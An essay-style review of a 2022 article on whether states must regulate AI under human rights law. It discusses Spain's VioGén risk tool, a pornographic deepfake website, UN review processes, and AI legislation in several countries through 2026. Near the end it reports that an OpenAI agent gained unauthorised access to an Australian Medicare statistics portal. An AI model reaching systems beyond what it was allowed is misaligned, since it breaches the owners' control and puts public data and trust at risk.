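Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the Interior Ministry is preparing another protocol, based on a study of dozens of killings and attempted killings, and that the next government will have to put it into practice. According to RTVE, the new indicators will include digital harassment and economic control.

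### A website that makes pornographic deepfakes

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa use the name "System Y" for a website they don't want to promote. A user uploads a photograph of someone's face, previews the result and receives pornographic pictures or videos with that face on another person's body. Most of the bodies in the website's database are women's. The authors cite an estimate that more than 95% of deepfake videos online in 2019 were pornographic. They object to the use of people's images without consent, rather than to pornography. They also avoid the phrase "revenge porn", because most of the website's users are not seeking revenge.

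This is the strongest of their examples. Unlike Nadia and VioGén, which were meant to protect people's rights, this website exists to violate them, so it has no comparable benefit to weigh against the harm. The example supports a duty to prohibit some uses of AI in advance, especially after *K.U. v. Finland*, where the European Court of Human Rights faulted Finland for leaving a child without protection against a known kind of online abuse.

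However, a state could meet that duty without regulating AI in general. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa think a criminal ban may not be particularly difficult, since many countries already punish people who distribute intimate images without consent. New South Wales extended its law to cover images altered to show a person's private parts or a private act. A short amendment of this kind would fill the gap.

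Several governments have since acted in roughly this way. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish such images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing manipulated sexual images where this is likely to cause serious harm. Australia's federal government has "banned deepfake pornography", according to the Prime Minister's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026).

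Laws against publishing or sharing apply most clearly to the person who distributes a picture, so they may not fully cover System Y, whose business is making it. A country that also bans the tool may be unable to enforce the ban against an operator abroad. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa therefore expect states to need the kind of cooperation they already use against child sexual abuse material.

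### The eight questions

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa draw on the three examples for eight questions that a government should ask about its own law. In shortened form, they are:

1. Is the state prepared to balance risks to different people's rights, and to decide whose rights come first?
2. How should it decide when AI may replace a system run by humans, if the change helps some people and harms others?
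3. How can its rules make AI systems take account of people who belong to several vulnerable groups at once?
4. Can its law deal with harms that are minor in each case but severe across a whole society?
5. Can its law adapt to new kinds of violation?
6. Who should monitor these systems, and by what standards?
7. Should the state ban some uses in advance, or wait for harm and then offer a remedy?
8. Is it ready to cooperate with other states against abuses that it cannot police alone?

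VioGén shows how hard some of these questions are to answer. A high rating may protect a woman while leading to restrictions on a man who would not have attacked her again, and it may affect their children's contact with him. The man has some protection, because he can appear at a hearing with a lawyer and only a judge can issue a restraining order. But somebody still has to choose the cut-off between risk levels, which is partly a decision about how many false alarms to accept. González-Prieto and colleagues count false alarms only as wasted police resources, so tuning a model to their measure would leave out the rights of the accused unless the law or the ministry required otherwise.

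Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa propose switching to AI gradually, through a hybrid system that would start by giving the new model a small weight, perhaps 10%, and increase it only if repeat violence declined. This seems sensible, and it would let the police reverse a mistake early. But where the old and new models disagree, the hybrid picks a result at random between their two predictions, so two women who gave identical answers could receive different levels of protection. A court might reasonably ask how the state could justify that.

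González Escarramán was an immigrant and a woman of colour. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa ask whether VioGén accounted for the distinct problems she may have faced, such as finding housing. Spain offers housing assistance to victims, but not necessarily to those with a low risk rating.

A later study by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues makes this concern more pressing. They examined whether foreign-born women suffer less repeat violence or just return to the police less often. Among women killed by partners or former partners after an earlier report in 2015–2021, they found five times as many foreign-born women as women born in Spain. They conclude that, at least among women who are eventually killed, the foreign-born do not suffer less violence after a first report. A model trained on reported attacks could therefore treat a lack of new reports as a lack of violence and give foreign-born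 women too little protection, and more data of the same kind would not correct this error.

Monitoring is a weak point too. Two contributors to a bulletin from Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia (2025), an association of Spanish judges, raised cases of police officers illegally accessing VioGén and questioned the transparency of its algorithm and the reliability of its assessments. Sánchez (2026) reported in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* that Spain's transparency council gave the Interior Ministry ten days in November 2026 to hand over records of technical incidents in both versions of the system. Outsiders can hardly judge whether the software is good enough if they need an order to learn how often it fails.

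### The objection to "tolerable" risk

Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna proposed in 2020 that designers who find that a system poses high risks to human rights should rework it until the risks are "tolerable". VioGén illustrates two of the reasons Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa distrust this way of weighing risks.

Rights can conflict. Reducing VioGén's false alarms may mean missing more women in danger, so a redesign that makes the risk tolerable for accused men may make it intolerable for victims. Overall improvements can also hide harm to a small group. For example, a new version could be 10% more accurate overall and still be worse for foreign-born women.

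The authors worry about risks that nobody can estimate, and about harms that are very unlikely but so large that the only option is never to use the system. None of their three examples involves the second kind.

These are good objections to adding up costs and benefits and leaving the result to designers, but they don't remove the need to weigh one against the other. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa's own first question requires governments to decide whom to favour and "who or what to sacrifice". They want public authorities to make that decision openly and set the priorities in law. Even then, a rule against using risky systems would not settle a case like VioGén, where women may die because the police adopt a bad model or because they keep an old one.

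## Reporting to the UN, and national AI law since 2022

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa propose that, as an interim step, every UN monitoring process should require governments to assess and report on their readiness for the human rights risks of AI. This would begin with the next round of the Universal Periodic Review and then extend to the treaty bodies. Reviewers could use the eight questions for governments as a framework. A state would then have to carry out its duty to consider in public, where others could challenge its reasoning.

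The proposal requires few new procedures. Before a treaty body reviews a state, it normally sends the government a list of issues to answer in writing. Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa want AI on every such list, because each committee knows its own field and can see how the risks differ between groups. For example, the committee on disability rights might ask about assistants like Nadia, and the CEDAW Committee might ask about the stereotypes they reinforce. The Universal Periodic Review is less suited to this because dozens of governments share each three-and-a-half-hour review, so a delegation could hardly work through eight questions about AI.

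Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa expect two benefits. Governments may come to acknowledge that people who use and operate AI systems must answer for the damage they cause, and the discussion may prevent some of that damage. The second benefit, which the authors consider perhaps more important, is that states could learn from each other and write rules that suit their own circumstances. This seems more likely than the first, since a government can copy another state's rule without admitting that it has failed anyone.

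Neither process can enforce its recommendations. In the Universal Periodic Review, a government can "note" a recommendation instead of accepting it. A treaty body can raise the matter again, but often only years later. The proposal might therefore work on a government that has never examined its law, but it would do little about one that has examined it and decided not to act.

### What UN bodies have done about AI

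The 2022 article says the UN had neglected the subject, quoting a 2018 comment that UN human rights bodies had paid it "very little sustained and substantive attention". That was somewhat out of date by 2022. In 2020 the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination told states to adopt legislative, administrative or other measures before their police buy or use algorithmic profiling systems. The Committee on the Rights of the Child discussed automated systems in its 2021 guidance on the digital environment.

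The Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024) describes a report in which the UN human rights office mapped what treaty bodies and other UN bodies had recommended on digital technologies, including AI. But general guidance does not make each government account for its own law. Neither the treaty bodies nor the Universal Periodic Review appears to have adopted the standing requirement that Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa proposed, and it is hard to say how often reviewers have questioned individual governments about AI.

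The "next round" of the Universal Periodic Review is now nearly over, having begun in October 2022 and lasting until 2027, according to APC, a network that works on internet rights. The first governments in this round were reviewed just before OpenAI released ChatGPT and will not be reviewed again until the following round. UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) treats the gap between rounds in 2027 as an opportunity to improve the process. That gap would be a natural time to add a question about AI.

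The UN has moved closer to Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa's position on states' duties to people. In 2025 a United Nations report on business and human rights described the uptake of AI by states and companies as "mainly unregulated" and warned that existing routes to a remedy were struggling to keep up. In June 2026 the High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report on states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system. According to a summary from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report found that these obligations had received comparatively little attention.

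The High Commissioner wants states to look for harms that build up across a group, fund oversight bodies, and let people contest decisions made with AI. The report also goes well beyond a duty to consider. It applies the precautionary principle to ordinary administration by recommending that states refrain from using AI in welfare, border control or policing, or prohibit it, where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks.

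For companies, however, the High Commissioner recommends a "smart mix" of regulation and incentives, which leaves governments considerable choice. None of the report's recommendations are binding. The report also relies heavily on human rights impact assessments, which Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa thought other writers were too quick to assume were adequate.

### From one proposal to several laws

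The EU proposal that Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa described in 2022 became the AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as using AI to exploit vulnerable people, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, including hiring, welfare, policing and asylum.

Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa worry most about these everyday uses, and the EU has had particular trouble with its rules for them. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, wrote that Europe was "struggling to implement" its high-risk rules. Until they apply, a job applicant rejected by a biased system has to rely mainly on older equality and data protection law. So a state can pass a comprehensive AI statute and still leave people without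 its most relevant protections for years.

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, adopted a convention on AI and human rights in May 2024. When the 2022 article came out, experts had only drafted possible elements of it. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it offers limited support for a duty to regulate. Like the Covenant, it lets states choose between legislation and other measures, and it gives them latitude over how to deal with private companies. It comes closer to the duty to consider, because states that join must assess whether certain uses need a ban or moratorium. They must also report periodically on what they have done, much as Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa wanted under the existing treaties.

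South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have also passed AI laws. Bello y Villarino and Fraser think that governments in the region are legislating mainly to give themselves powers to respond when they see a need. The three laws differ a good deal:

- South Korea's law took effect in January 2026 and places duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI, including systems for hiring and lending.
- Japan's 2025 law mostly promotes AI and has no penalties for companies.
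- Taiwan's law, passed in December 2025, sets out principles and directs the government to review existing law against them, which resembles the duty to consider.

The United States and the United Kingdom still had no comprehensive AI law in March 2026. Bello y Villarino and Fraser point out that the US government had nevertheless kept strong safeguards for its own use of AI. Such safeguards help a state meet its duty to respect human rights, but they do little to protect people from private companies.

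"Wait and see" is therefore less common than it was in 2022. But a state may pass an AI law to attract investment, protect national security or satisfy voters, so the new laws do not show that governments believe human rights law requires them to act. The laws would count as evidence of a legal duty only if governments passed them at least partly because they thought they were obliged to.

### How AI laws treat harm to women

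An AI law may also do little for the people it ought to protect. Vijeyarasa (2023), in *Gendered Harms and the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, compared how laws and bills in seven jurisdictions dealt with harm to women. She looked at systems that deny women jobs or loans, and at systems that reinforce stereotypes, such as an image search that mostly returns women for "nurse" and men for "doctor". She also pointed out that women have less access to knowledge about AI and less influence over its design.

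Vijeyarasa found that the United States, Japan, China and Australia addressed these harms weakly. Japan relied on designers to do the right thing. China had binding rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms, but the fairness principles she examined were non-binding and did not mention gender. She was more hopeful about the EU, Canada and Brazil, although all three were still working on their main AI bills.

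Canada's bill would have restricted "biased output", while allowing systems to treat groups differently to prevent or reduce disadvantage. Vijeyarasa applied this idea to VioGén. The system could take account of race or immigration status and rate an immigrant woman as high-risk at a lower threshold. That might help with the underreporting that researchers have since found among foreign-born women in Spain. She acknowledged that it could also make some ratings wrongly high.

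The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the Canadian Parliament was prorogued. But Canada already had a directive requiring most federal institutions to test automated systems for unintended bias. For systems above a certain level of risk, they must also carry out a "Gender-Based Analysis Plus", which examines effects on gender alongside other characteristics. Vijeyarasa considered this the directive's standout feature. It fits poorly with the 2022 claim that protection requires legislation and not just policy, because the safeguard was a government policy and it outlasted the bill. However, the directive does not cover private employers or banks, and a later government could withdraw it without a vote in parliament.

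Brazil's newer bill, No. 2338/2023, would prohibit AI systems that disproportionately affect people because of characteristics such as gender, race or class. It would also create a regulator and make suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for damage. The Brazilian Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

Only the EU's bill had become law by then, and in a weaker form than Vijeyarasa had hoped for. She had praised European Parliament amendments that would have made gender equality a general principle for AI systems and promoted AI literacy across society with attention to gender balance. The final Act moved the principle to its non-binding preamble and required companies to ensure AI literacy mainly among their own staff.

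### Australia from 2024 to 2026

In Australia, Vijeyarasa found no AI-specific law against gender discrimination. Women would have to rely on existing discrimination law, and somebody would have to bring a test case to find out whether it was good enough.

The Australian government seemed ready to go further in September 2024, when it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. Regulators would have considered the danger to rights under both Australian and international human rights law when deciding which uses were high-risk. This was fairly close to what the 2022 article had called for.

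In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the guardrails. It said existing frameworks "can apply to AI and other emerging technologies" and promised to monitor developments and respond to problems as they arose. It also created an AI Safety Institute but abandoned a proposed advisory body of AI experts.

Bello y Villarino and Fraser called the result a "wait and see" approach. AI systems can be complex, opaque and partly autonomous, which makes it hard to establish who is liable for harm. The government had recognised such difficulties years earlier but had not systematically fixed them. Courts had decided almost no test cases in negligence, administrative, discrimination or consumer law. Public agencies, by contrast, had too many policies to follow, with at least 21 at state and federal level on their use of AI.

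They base their criticism mainly on the value of predictable rules and the weakness of existing law, and do not invoke a human rights duty to regulate. They also express more sympathy for hesitant governments than the 2022 article does. They cite Collingridge's dilemma to explain why countries differ, and accept that Australia has limited influence over an industry based largely abroad.

Australia's position in early 2026 shows a weakness in the duty to consider. The government had consulted the public, identified gaps and published a proposal to fill them, but had then put the proposal aside. If the duty requires only consideration, Australia had probably complied. But a state that knows where its law falls short has less excuse for leaving people unprotected than one that has never looked. The duty has little value unless a state must also act on what it finds or give a good reason for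 not acting.

The government changed course on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory AI standards. The governing party's summary, *AI in Australia's interests* (Australian Labor Party, 2026), lists energy, water and safety requirements and a promise that companies will not train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards, as the law firm White & Case explains in *Australian AI Update*.

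The government did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access on 18 June to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported the breach in September by emailing a generic public inbox, according to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026). The government commissioned a review and had accepted all 18 of its recommendations by 10 November, when Albanese announced an AI safety regulator, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

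The breach therefore cannot explain the decision to introduce standards, but it clearly shaped the safety rules. It also exposed a possible gap in the law. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law.

### Frontier developers and everyday uses

The regulator would enforce six standards on frontier AI companies that operate in Australia. As So lists them, companies would have to:

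- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and mitigate major risks from their models
- inform the government of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessments of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the standards and the technology change

The same legislation would set renewable energy requirements for data centres and protect copyright. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects it in early 2027. The government has not yet specified the penalties.

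These rules would bind private companies, which is more than Australia has had. But they would mostly not cover the ordinary software that concerns Bello y Villarino and Vijeyarasa. Government documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, ABC News reported. If an employer bought a small, specialised program that unfairly ranked women below men, the frontier standards would not apply to the program. If the program ran on a frontier model, they would apply to the company that developed the model, but probably not to the employer.

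The Australian Government deals with everyday uses separately, in a July 2026 release, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, that sets out five areas of work. Ministers promise to legislate a "Digital Duty of Care", which would require AI companies to build in safety and address potential harm. Their other commitments are looser: to consult on privacy reform, pursue workplace safety through a forum, examine options in consumer law, and develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The release also mentions existing offences for sharing sexual deepfakes and work towards banning "nudify" apps. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomed the government's renewed energy but asked whether the plan was coherent.

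A more modest rule takes effect on 10 December 2026 under privacy amendments that parliament passed in 2024. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make decisions with significant effects on people. The rule also covers programs that contribute substantially and directly to such decisions, so it can apply to decision support systems. It only requires disclosure, so a rejected applicant might learn that a program was involved without gaining any new right to a fair result.

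In July 2023, a royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that affected hundreds of thousands of people, called for legal reform of automated decision-making. Three years later, ministers were still promising to develop a framework. By contrast, the government announced a regulator and detailed safety standards about two months after learning of the Medicare breach. There are good reasons to act quickly on AI agents that break into government systems, but automated welfare decisions had already done far more harm to Australians.

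Albanese's reported reasons for the November plan were security, public trust and the economic opportunities of AI. Neither these remarks nor the ministers' July release mentions human rights law. The new standards are therefore poor evidence that the government thinks human rights law obliges it to regulate AI. The omission does not put Australia in breach, since a state can comply with a duty without mentioning it.

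The government will have to address human rights when it introduces its bill, because Australian law requires every federal bill to come with a statement of its compatibility with seven core UN human rights treaties. But the authors are concerned with what a government leaves out, and a bill that covers only frontier developers could pass this test while leaving welfare and hiring software largely unaffected.

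UN reviewers could press Australia on those omissions, but on the usual schedule its next Universal Periodic Review will not take place until about 2030 or 2031. The Human Rights Council adopted the outcome of the latest review at its session of 15 June to 7 July 2026, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council*. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on the fourth day of that session, and the government did not find out until September.
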